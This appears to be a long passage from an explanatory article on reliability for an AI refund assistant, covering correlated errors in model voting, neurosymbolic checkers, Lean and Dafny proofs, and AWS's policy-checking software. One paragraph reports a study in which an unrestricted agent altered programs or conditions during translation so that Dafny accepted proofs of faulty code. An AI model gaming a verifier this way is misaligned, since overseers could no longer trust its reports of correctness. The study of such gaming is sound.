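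The method assumes that independently written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this with 27 versions of one program in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to the embedded-systems writer Jack Ganssle. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level for the problem they studied. In a later analysis, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) describe the individual versions as extremely reliable, but more than one version failed on the same input far more often than expected.

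Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had misstated it. The experiment tested only whether failures were statistically independent, so it does not show that voting among versions is useless.

Failures can coincide even if the programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, each version fails on half of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails 1% of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01% of inputs, but here they do so on 0.5%, 50 times as often. If the failing versions give the same wrong output, a majority of 15 versions is also wrong half the time on the hard inputs, so its overall error rate is 1%, the same as a single version's.

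Testing cannot easily show that failures are independent at very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about life-critical software, but it also applies to refunds. To show with 95% confidence that at most one request in 100,000 fails, the airline would need about 300,000 test requests with no failures, which is as many as the assistant handles in 300 days.

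### Different models, same mistakes

An airline could have models from different companies vote on each of its assistant's steps, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than others did. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

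Kim and colleagues also studied the use of one model to judge the answers of others. The judge usually overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. Shared errors therefore remain a problem when a second model checks answers instead of voting on them.

Newer models still make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, without access to documents. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

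Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's poor result to these shared errors. Part of the gap must also come from the weaker models, whose votes counted as much as Gemini's even though the weakest scored only 0.577. But unequal accuracy alone cannot explain the result. The models averaged about 0.75, so a majority of 15 would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. The test may have caused some of the shared errors, since two of the ten hardest questions required a document the models had not received and a third had a mistake in an answer option.

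At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence, because at least one of 15 random guessers would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

### How many voters there really are

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, express the effect of correlation as an effective number of voters, using a formula that they credit to Kish. If every pair of N voters has an error correlation of r, then

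N(effective) = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

This is the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much as the average of the N correlated ones. For 15 voters with r = 0.5, it is 15/8, or about 1.9. Adding more voters never raises it above 1/r, which here is 2.

The formula describes how much an average varies, so it can make voting look more useful than it is. In the example with 2% hard inputs, the correlation between versions is also about 0.5. By this formula, fifteen versions are equivalent to almost two independent ones, but their majority is wrong exactly as often as a single version.

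Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. Depending on the model, 30 copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent voters. On school mathematics, a single copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right on 54% of the questions. But increasing the team from 2 copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. As the team grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, even if that answer is wrong.

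These results come from an unfavourable setting because the prompts asked for the answer before any explanation. Two of the models reasoned first anyway, and voting among 30 copies improved their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The other models' accuracy changed by between −1 and +1 point.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculated how far even the best way of combining answers can reduce errors. In their model, each voter has a hidden score on each question and errs if the score is too low. Part of the score is common to all the voters, and ρ is the correlation between any two voters' scores. With an unlimited number of voters, the error rate is still

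Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ),

where e is the error rate of a single voter and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. If e is 1% and ρ is 0.5, the minimum is 0.05%, or one wrong step in 2,000. For a ten-step refund, that is about one failed request in 200. The hidden correlation ρ is not the same quantity as r, so a value measured for one cannot go into the other's formula.

### Reducing correlation and what it costs

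Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more but does not necessarily make the vote more accurate. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for one model, the copies' errors became less correlated, and there was more often at least one copy with the right answer. The accuracy of the vote did not change, because the additional answers were spread over different mistakes.

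Letting the model reason before it answers seems to help more. The two models that reasoned first had an average correlation of 0.66, against 0.81 for the rest, though they may also have differed in other ways. Reasoning makes every vote longer and more expensive. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, so that one bad wording does not cause errors in every run. They have not tested this, and rewording can change what the question means.

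Voters can also exchange answers and revise them. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiments, two rounds of revision by five copies of a model raised accuracy on school mathematics from 34% to 62%. The improvement was almost as large with one partner as with 29, so most of it probably came from reasoning again. In most of the subjects tested, the largest teams did slightly worse than medium-sized ones, perhaps because members adopt a mistake that several others share.

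Mixing models from different companies reduces correlation, but it may require using weaker models. Turkmen and colleagues found correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family on medical questions, and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. Five models chosen by their method to complement each other had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A method that put more weight on diversity chose several weak models, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%. The best single model had an error rate of 16.9% in one run, so even the complementary group was only slightly better.

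Fortuna and Bertalanič likewise found that the best mixture of five models scored 83.2%, while its strongest member alone scored 86.8%. Mixing worked better for rough numerical estimates, where five models from different developers had a smaller average error than the best of them alone. Averaging lets one model's overestimate cancel another's underestimate, but votes for different fare types can't be averaged.

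A system can examine why the answers differ instead of counting votes. Yang and colleagues' AgentAuditor finds the first point at which the chains of reasoning diverge and has a trained model judge which continuation is better supported. It scored about three percentage points higher than majority voting on average. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time. A model that judged the complete answers did about as well as voting, or slightly worse. The tests used small models, and AgentAuditor can choose the right answer only if at least one of the answers it compares is right.

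### Less tidy tasks

Meyerson and colleagues have also tried a version of MAKER that works out the steps itself. Some model calls propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals. The software repeats this until the problems are simple enough to solve, then uses voting to choose how to combine the answers. With a large enough k, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones, both well above the results for a single call. Multiplication is still a well-defined task, with an exact method and one right answer.

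Voting is harder on open-ended tasks because runs can give different answers that are all acceptable. Two confirmations of the same refund may both be correct but share no sentences, so a vote that compares their text would count them as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge which answers mean the same thing, but its mistakes would affect the count. They also leave open whether some important tasks cannot be split into steps that a model usually gets right.

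Splitting a task also makes later steps depend on how an early step summarised the facts. Suppose a customer writes that she flew to her grandmother's funeral, and every run of the first step records her message as an ordinary refund request. Since MAKER gives each later call only the current state, the remaining nine steps would not receive her message. The assistant could then apply the wrong rule even if the winning answer at every step led by a wide margin.

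## Combining learned models with symbolic checkers

Voting cannot remove a mistake that every run makes. A symbolic system, which applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, can catch some of these mistakes because it does not tend to make the same ones. For example, the airline can have a program compare every refund with the fare the customer paid. Researchers call a system *neurosymbolic* if it combines a learned neural network with a symbolic part.

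### What each kind of system does well

For several decades, most AI was symbolic. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Stanford University's MYCIN, for example, recommended antibiotics using several hundred rules and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice. In 1984 Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a similar form. It now holds more than 25 million statements, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). Cyc can combine the rules that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, and conclude that seeing your child would make you smile. But not everyone loves their children, and rules about everyday life have too many exceptions to list.

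Neural networks overtook symbolic systems in the early 2010s. They learn from examples, so they can handle photographs and ordinary language, which nobody can fully describe in rules. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that methods based on search, learning and large amounts of computing power had repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge. Critics of the essay point to the best chess program, Stockfish, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves. Academic interest in such hybrids has grown quickly since about 2021.

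Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position: Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, describe a neural network called SATNet that solved 98.3% of Sudoku puzzles like those it was trained on, which had 31 to 42 digits filled in. On puzzles with 17 to 34 digits filled in, it solved 3.2%. The rules were identical, but the network had learned patterns that matched the rules only on puzzles like those in its training data. One of the fastest ordinary Sudoku programs solves even the hardest puzzles in about 42 millionths of a second. Such programs follow the rules on every puzzle, but they cannot read a photograph of one.

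### Four ways to combine them

The computer scientist Henry Kautz classifies hybrid systems partly by which component calls the other. This matters to engineers because the calling component determines whether an answer can reach the user unchecked.

In *propose and check*, a model suggests an answer and a symbolic program accepts or rejects it. This suits tasks whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. To check a finished Sudoku, a program only has to confirm that every row, column and box contains nine different digits. In the refund assistant, the program could block any payment larger than the fare paid minus any earlier refund.

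In *tool use*, the model controls the process and calls a calculator, a program or a planner when it needs one. Program-Aided Language models, for instance, turn a question into Python code, run the code, and put the result back into words. Tool use is easy to add to an existing agent and suits tasks that include exact calculation. However, Kong and colleagues, citing work by Subbarao Kambhampati and others, list three ways it fails: the model answers without calling the tool, describes the problem to it incorrectly, or ignores its result. If the refund assistant can type its own amount into the confirmation after the calculator has returned a different one, the calculator does not guarantee that the confirmed amount is correct.

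Developers can also *build the rules into training*. One way is to add a penalty for breaking them:

L = L(data) + λ L(rules),

where λ sets the weight of the rules. Logic tensor networks do this by giving each logical statement a truth value between 0 and 1, so that training can adjust the network gradually towards satisfying it. d’Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, recommends giving a network general rules to reduce the data it needs, and lets later data overrule rules that turn out to be wrong. This suits fields in which the rules have exceptions or experts are unsure of them. It doesn't suit a rule that must never be broken, because a trained network can still break it on a new input. Some simple constraints are an exception. The formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, for example, makes them add up to one whatever the network computes.

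In the fourth arrangement, *a symbolic program calls a network for perception*. NeurASP uses a network to read the digits in a picture of a Sudoku and a logic solver to fill in the rest. It needed 25 training examples, whereas a network that also had to learn the rules needed 216,000. The comparison is unequal because people had written the rules down for NeurASP, but Kong and colleagues reply that needing fewer examples is the advantage they claim. NeurASP's completed grids always obey the rules, given the digits the network reports, but if the network misreads a 3 as an 8, the solver may solve a different puzzle from the one in the picture.

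The airline could build its assistant as a conventional program that calls the model only to read the message, identify the customer, determine the fare type, find the rule and write the confirmation. Code would find the booking, check the dates, look for earlier refunds, calculate the amount and send the payment. If the code made no mistakes, the assistant would get 0.99^5, or about 95.1%, of requests right. It would fail about 49 times a day instead of 96, with the same model.

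### Search guided by a network: AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) can produce correct proofs with a language model that is often wrong, because a symbolic engine derives the proof steps. It works on geometry problems from mathematical olympiads, which are contests for secondary-school students. The engine first derives everything it can from the given facts, such as which angles must be equal. If this doesn't reach the conclusion, the language model suggests an addition to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The model learned to make such suggestions from synthetic problems that a symbolic program had generated. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program.

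A poor suggestion wastes time, but it can't put a false step into the proof, because the engine derives every step by fixed rules.

AlphaProof applies the same idea to other areas of mathematics through Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. A mathematician writes a theorem in Lean as a precise statement and proves it with a series of commands called tactics. A tactic might split a claim into two cases or apply a known theorem. After each one, Lean reports which goals remain to be proved. AlphaProof works through this cycle automatically:

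1. The network receives the remaining goals. It proposes several tactics and estimates how promising the position is.
2. Lean runs each tactic. It returns an error if the tactic is invalid and a new list of goals if it is valid.
3. A search program, similar to those that play chess and Go, spends most of its effort on the positions that the network rates highly.
4. When a line of tactics leaves no goals, Lean has a complete proof, which its small central program, the kernel, checks.
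5. The proof becomes training material, so the network gets better at choosing tactics.

For this training, another model translated millions of problems into Lean. A faulty translation usually did little harm, since it was still a mathematical statement the network could practise on.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and an improved AlphaGeometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems also used a lot of computation and took up to three days on a problem, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. A participant in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2024) remarked that the students would also have solved far more with three days.

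Later systems have kept this division of labour. Kong and colleagues report that BFS-Prover-V2, which uses Lean to check every step of its search, proved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of school and contest mathematics. They compare this with about 53% for Kimina-Prover with one attempt per problem. The two systems use different networks and unequal amounts of computation, so the difference in their scores does not measure the checker's contribution.

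### Critics that return errors: LLM-Modulo

AlphaProof's search discards a bad step and tries another. In LLM-Modulo, a framework that Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University proposed in 2024, the model also gets an explanation of what was wrong. The model drafts a complete plan and passes it to several external critics. One critic might check that every action is possible when its turn comes, and another that the plan stays within budget. A controlling program collects the errors they report, adds them to the prompt and has the model write a new draft. The cycle repeats until the plan passes every critic or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

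The critics have to be external because a model tends to evaluate a draft using the same learned associations that produced it. In the refund assistant, a critic might return "proposed refund $420; fare paid $380", which gives the model much more information than "wrong" would.

Kambhampati's group had already tested the loop in 2023 on Blocksworld, where a planner must rearrange stacks of blocks one block at a time. On its own, GPT-4 produced a correct plan for about a third of the problems. When a symbolic checker reported the errors in its plans for up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of a sample of 50. Part of this gain comes from the extra attempts. But if each attempt had an independent one-in-three chance of success, 15 attempts would solve more than 99% of the problems, so GPT-4 must have kept failing on some of them even after the checker reported its errors. When the researchers replaced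 the names of the blocks and actions with unrelated words, the loop solved only about 10%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment shows that a checker can improve results only if the model sometimes proposes a good answer.

Kong and colleagues cite a larger improvement on a delivery problem in which a vehicle must reach each of 100 places within a set period. Earlier networks produced impossible routes in 38.22% of cases. A newer system that repairs its routes over ten rounds reduced this to 0.03%, though the newer network itself may account for some of the reduction.

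A loop that runs out of attempts still has to produce something. Kong and colleagues therefore add a conventional solver as a fallback. If f(x) is the network's proposal and g(x) the solver's answer, the system's output is

- f(x), if the checker accepts it
- g(x), otherwise.

Every answer then has either passed the checker or come from a solver that follows the same rules, so no answer breaks those rules, however poor the network is. The refund assistant has no solver that can settle every request, but it could pass unresolved requests to staff.

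However, their own Sudoku example is a weak argument for using the network. The best network they tested solves 89.5% of unfamiliar puzzles, and the solver handles the remaining 10.5%. But the network takes about 10 milliseconds per puzzle, more than 200 times as long as a fast solver needs for the hardest ones. If the digits are already in a database, it makes sense to use the solver alone. The network is useful only if the solver is too slow or cannot read the input.

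### Proofs and tests for software written by AI

Models now write a lot of software, and developers mostly check it with unit tests. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It covers that input only. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, gives the example of a Python function that should add 1 to every number in a list and then take the average. A faulty version adds 1 to the total instead:

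- correct: (sum of (x + 1) for every x) / n
- faulty: (sum of x + 1) / n.

Both versions give the same result for a list of one number, so the faulty version would pass a thousand tests on one-number lists. For the list 0, 0, the correct result is 1 and the faulty version gives 1/2. A refund program could make the same mistake by adding a tax once per booking instead of once per passenger, and tests with single travellers would not reveal it.

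A machine-checked proof covers every allowed input. Dafny, a language designed for verification, lets a programmer state what must be true before a function runs and what must be true when it finishes. For a function that adds 1 to each number in a list and returns the average, the list must not be empty, and the result must equal the original average plus 1. Dafny then tries to prove that the function meets the second condition whenever the first holds. It can prove this for a correct version of the function once it has the fact that adding 1 to each of n numbers adds n to their sum.

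Loops are a common obstacle to proving a program correct, because a loop may repeat any number of times. The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts, stays true after every repetition, and implies the desired result when the loop ends. Suppose a program adds up the refunds on a booking, ticket by ticket, and the airline wants proof that the total never exceeds what the customer paid. One invariant is "the refunds added so far are no more than the price of the tickets processed so far". It is true at the start because both amounts are zero, and it stays true if no ticket's refund exceeds its price. When the loop ends, every ticket has been processed, so the total refund is no more than the customer paid for the booking.

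No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every program, but a model can guess one and a verifier can check the guess. *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for C programs that first tries simple invariants without a model. This solved 75 of 499 problems. For the rest, an open model proposed invariants, and the verifier kept the parts it could prove and reported what had failed. With the best model, the system solved 431 problems in total, or 86.4%. If it runs out of attempts, it reports "unknown".

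Those problems came with a formal statement of what to prove. Most Python programs have only a description in English, so Lahiri had an AI agent translate each program and its conditions into Dafny. He tested 103 correct programs and 103 faulty ones:

| Method | Programs given a verdict | Share of verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| A model judges the program | 206 | 72% |
| An agent translates and proves without restrictions | nearly all | 50% |
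| Separate, restricted stages with Dafny | 128 | 92% |

Dafny accepted the unrestricted agent's proofs for 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones. Dafny worked correctly, but it can only check the version it receives, and an agent trying to get a proof accepted can change the program or its conditions during translation. Lahiri's method splits the work into stages, hides the goal during translation, and blocks later changes to the translated program. It calls a program faulty only after proving that a particular input breaks the condition, because the agent may fail to find a proof even when the program is correct.

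The restricted method was wrong on about 10 programs, compared with about 58 for the model acting as judge, but it gave no verdict on 78. Most of its mistakes came from wrong assumptions about which inputs were allowed. The programs were short, with a median length of seven lines.

Tests remain useful because they take few resources and run the real program in its real environment. But tests can be wrong, as OpenAI's 2026 audits found for SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repair tasks graded by automatic tests. Kong and colleagues describe a coding system that raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91% by running tests it had written itself and retrying after failures. They count this as support for certified correctness, but about one program in eleven was still wrong, and passing tests cannot rule out such errors.

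### What a proof checker guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions the statement uses, no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it. The user still has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms and does not contain "sorry", Lean's keyword for a step left unproved. There is also a small risk of a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs.

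The guarantee does not cover what people meant by the statement. If the refund deadline is now day 60, a proof that the program never pays after day 90 does not show that it enforces the deadline. The guarantee also does not cover a written argument that accompanies the Lean code, even if both reach the same conclusion.

A model that translates a proof into a formal language can correct an error along the way, so the checker's acceptance doesn't show that the original proof was right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative if x is at least −1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to put a false proof into Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while the expression equals 1. The model used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid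 proof, which Lean accepted.

The same gap appeared in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find its solution, and formalising and checking it took another 17. OpenAI published a paper with a Lean version, but Bastounis and colleagues found that some intermediate results differ between the two. In one place, the paper controls m derivatives of a function's solution with m + 4 derivatives of the function, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. The Lean result is weaker, so it does not confirm the paper's claim. Elsewhere the Lean code proves a different bound by a different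 method.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean proof may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided the formal statement is right. Mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the paper have to check that step themselves. Translating ordinary language into logic is also a problem for the airline's written rules.

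### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same unreleased model. They form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Most took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with formal proofs of all ten results.

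OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. It said an internal audit had found the problems.

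A tired referee can easily miss a plus sign that should be a minus, but Lean rejects any step that does not follow. When a result has a Lean proof, readers can therefore concentrate on whether the formal statement and its definitions match the paper's claim. Without one, somebody has to check every line of the proof, and then every paper that builds on the result. Most of the results have no Lean proof, and these are the ones that concern Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

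Nobody has published separate error rates for the formalised and unformalised results. Comparing them could mislead, because the results that were easiest to formalise may also have been the easiest to get right, and no expert has yet read most of the unformalised ones. The three withdrawals out of 722 therefore include only errors found in one day and are not an estimate of the total.

### Whether better models make the checker unnecessary

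The best evidence against adding a symbolic checker comes from the same olympiad. In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, an experimental OpenAI language model reached a gold-medal score. According to a post in the Lean Zulip chat archive (2025), it worked without tools, internet access or Lean, for about as long as the students. Nobody had to translate the problems into a formal language for it. The model gave no answer to the sixth problem, and Scientific American, in an interview with two of the model's developers, presented this as progress against hallucination. Sutton still holds that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

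Kong and colleagues regard this as the strongest objection to their position and offer three replies. First, they argue that networks still break strict rules, citing GPT-5's 33% on a hard set of Sudoku variants, but stronger models have since replaced GPT-5. Second, they cite the theorem that every computable model must err somewhere, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur in refund requests. Their third reply, an economic one, is more convincing. Even if a very large model obeyed the rules 99.99% of the time, a check that takes less than a millionth of a second would catch the remaining violations at almost no cost.

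Even when a model is highly accurate, users cannot tell which of its answers are wrong. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems and noted, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, also use Lean because unreliability limits how useful language models are in mathematical research. As models improve and take on harder problems, fewer people can judge the results, so mechanical checks may become more valuable.

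Kong and colleagues say they would be proved wrong by a purely neural system that, without a checker, breaks the rules on fewer than 1% of unfamiliar problems in a test specified beforehand. A system could pass that test and still be far too unreliable for the airline, because a violation rate of 1% would mean 100 bad payments in 10,000 requests.

Another objection is that an agent can call a solver when it needs one. They answer that this works only if the surrounding software forces the call and treats the solver's result as final. For the same reason, they would let a model translate the problem into Lean, since a symbolic checker still makes the final check, but not judge the proof, since it will sometimes accept a wrong one.

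For the airline, the most important objection is that real rules are messier than Sudoku's. Kong and colleagues limit their recommendation to tasks where people can state the rules, checking takes little computation, and violations have serious consequences. For other tasks, they recommend checking whatever rules can be stated. In drug discovery, for example, a program can enforce the known laws of chemical bonding while a network estimates whether a compound is poisonous. If no solution satisfies all the rules, a solver can prove this and show which rules conflict, whereas a network might offer a plausible guess.

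A program can easily check only part of a refund decision. It can check the amount, the date and earlier payments against the database, but it can't as easily check whether "I flew out to say goodbye to Gran" is a request for a bereavement fare. Suppose that 80 of the 96 wrong payments in 10,000 requests break a rule that the program can test, and the other 16 result from a misread message or the wrong fare type. The program would stop the 80 but approve the other 16, because each would be correct if the facts the model supplied were true.

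## Checking answers against written rules with a logic solver

Automated Reasoning checks, a product that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in August 2025, turns a prose document, such as an airline's refund policy, into logic and tests a chatbot's answers against it. Language models translate the text, a task known as autoformalisation, and a logic solver makes the deductions. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all of whom worked at AWS, describes the method and its results.

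### Turning a policy into rules

The software first splits the policy document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that express a rule and writes them as variables and formulas. A promise of refunds after a five-hour delay might become a number called departureDelay, a true-or-false variable called refundable, and the rule

departureDelay ≥ 5 → refundable,

where the arrow means "if … then". If a formula is malformed, the model receives the error message and tries again. The software then combines the passages, merging variables whose descriptions have similar meanings.

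People can correct the result before anyone relies on it. The software warns them about unused variables and contradictory rules, and it displays the rules in plain English using fixed templates, so no model can misstate them. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two kinds of test. The first tests the rules: the software generates a scenario from them, such as a six-hour delay without a refund, and a person says whether the policy allows it. The second uses sample questions and answers, and also tests the translation of ordinary language into logic.

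Careful reviewers can read every rule of a short policy. A 274-page document that An and colleagues tried produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

### Checking an answer

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P (the facts of the case) and a conclusion C (the claim in the answer). The solver compares the translations by meaning, so differently written formulas can still agree. The confidence in "if P, then C" is the share of translations that imply it. By default, all three must imply it.

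The solver then checks the claim against the policy's rules. To find out whether C follows, it adds the opposite of C to the rules and premises and searches for values of the variables that make everything true at once. If there are none, C must be true. The main verdicts are:

- *impossible*, if the premises contradict the rules
- *invalid*, if the rules and premises imply that C is false
- *valid*, if they imply that C is true
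- *satisfiable*, or undecided, if C could be either.

The software can also report that the translations differ, that it could not translate the text, or that the text is too complex. It only reports results, so the airline's own program has to hold back the payment.

A solver can find possibilities that a language model overlooks. In An and colleagues' example, a senior citizen with $35.40 wants to visit a park, and the obvious calculation gives a fee of $35.75. Two of Anthropic's Claude models accepted the answer that she could not afford to enter. The solver found that she could get in for $35.34 by buying discounted credits first.

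### One refund rule worked by hand

Under Ryanair's policy, passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. An and colleagues found the clause ambiguous, because it leaves open whether passengers who took the delayed flight qualify. It has two possible translations:

- A: departureDelay ≥ 5 → refundable
- B: (departureDelay ≥ 5 and not travelled) → refundable.

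Suppose the refund assistant's airline has the same clause. A customer writes that she took a flight that left six hours late and that she wants her money back. The assistant agrees to a refund. The premises are departureDelay = 6 and travelled, and the conclusion is refundable.

Under translation A, adding "not refundable" produces a contradiction, so the answer is valid. Under translation B, the rule does not apply to a passenger who travelled, so the answer is undecided. If the policy also says that passengers who travelled get no refund, translation B makes the answer invalid. Translation A then makes the case impossible, because the same passenger would be both entitled and not entitled to a refund. The solver's logic is correct all four times, but only somebody at the airline can decide which translation is right.

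The customer's message can be ambiguous too. If she writes "we were five hours late", two models might record a five-hour departure delay and the third an arrival delay. The confidence is then 2/3, so the software withholds its verdict and returns both translations, along with a case where they differ. But if all three models wrongly assume she meant the departure, the confidence is 1 and the software doesn't detect the mistake.

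### Amazon's test results

An and colleagues tested the software on questions about 59 documents, using answers that are right only under stated conditions. They made wrong answers by altering right ones, for instance by removing a necessary condition or reversing the claim. The test set had 377 right answers and 186 that the software should not accept. They ran each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody corrected the automatically written rules before the test.

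Their main measure is *soundness*, which they define as

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers accepted / all answers checked).

The software accepted 10 wrong answers, so its soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. However, it accepted only 169 of the 1,131 right answers, or 14.9%.

A checker that accepted nothing would have a soundness of 100%, so An and colleagues also report the share of right answers accepted. Soundness is also a poor measure of how far to trust an accepted answer, because it is calculated over all the answers checked, not just the accepted ones. Of the 179 answers that the software accepted, 5.6% were wrong. When the researchers had language models judge the answers and required three judgments to agree, 7.6% of the accepted answers were wrong, but the judges accepted more than twice as many right answers as the software did.

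The software accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, when it compared translations. With a single translation, it accepted 28.0% of right answers and 4.8% of wrong ones. When three translations had to agree, it accepted 14.9% of right answers and 1.8% of wrong ones.

In a test by An and colleagues, correcting the rules by hand led the software to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The test used Ryanair's refund policy and 62 answers, of which 44 were right and 18 wrong. With the automatic rules, the software accepted 11 right answers and 2 wrong ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it accepted 20 right answers (45.5%) and no wrong ones. But with so few wrong answers, a checker that accepts 15% of them on average would have about a 5% chance of accepting none. In addition, only about a third of the test answers were new to the people correcting the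 rules.

### The claim of "up to 99%"

AWS advertises a similar figure but calls it "accuracy". Its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define the term. AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Most readers would take this to mean that the product recognises up to 99 of every 100 correct responses.

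In the main test by An and colleagues, it recognised about 15 of every 100. Its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all verdicts that were right, was 42.4%. Only soundness was above 99%. "Up to" may refer to a better result on another test, but a buyer can't tell which.

Amazon made these measurements itself, and the altered dataset is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly. An and colleagues also note that errors introduced by a fixed procedure may not resemble the mistakes language models make. An airline would learn more by testing the product on its own assistant's past answers.

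### What the refund assistant would gain

Suppose that 9.6% of the refund assistant's answers are wrong and that a checker accepts 1% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the checker accepts about 1 of the 96 wrong ones and 542 of the 904 right ones, leaving 457 for a person to handle.

The table compares this assumed checker with two that An and colleagues measured. One is Amazon's software without human corrections, and the other is a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging answers after extended reasoning. The last column assumes that every wrong answer that passes causes a wrong payment.

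| Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Requests passed | Wrong among those passed | Wrong payments per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 9.6% | 960 |
| Assumed checker | 1% | 60% | 54% | 0.18% | 10 |
| Amazon's software | 1.8% | 14.9% | 14% | 1.3% | 17 |
| Model as judge | 8.8% | 55.0% | 51% | 1.7% | 84 |

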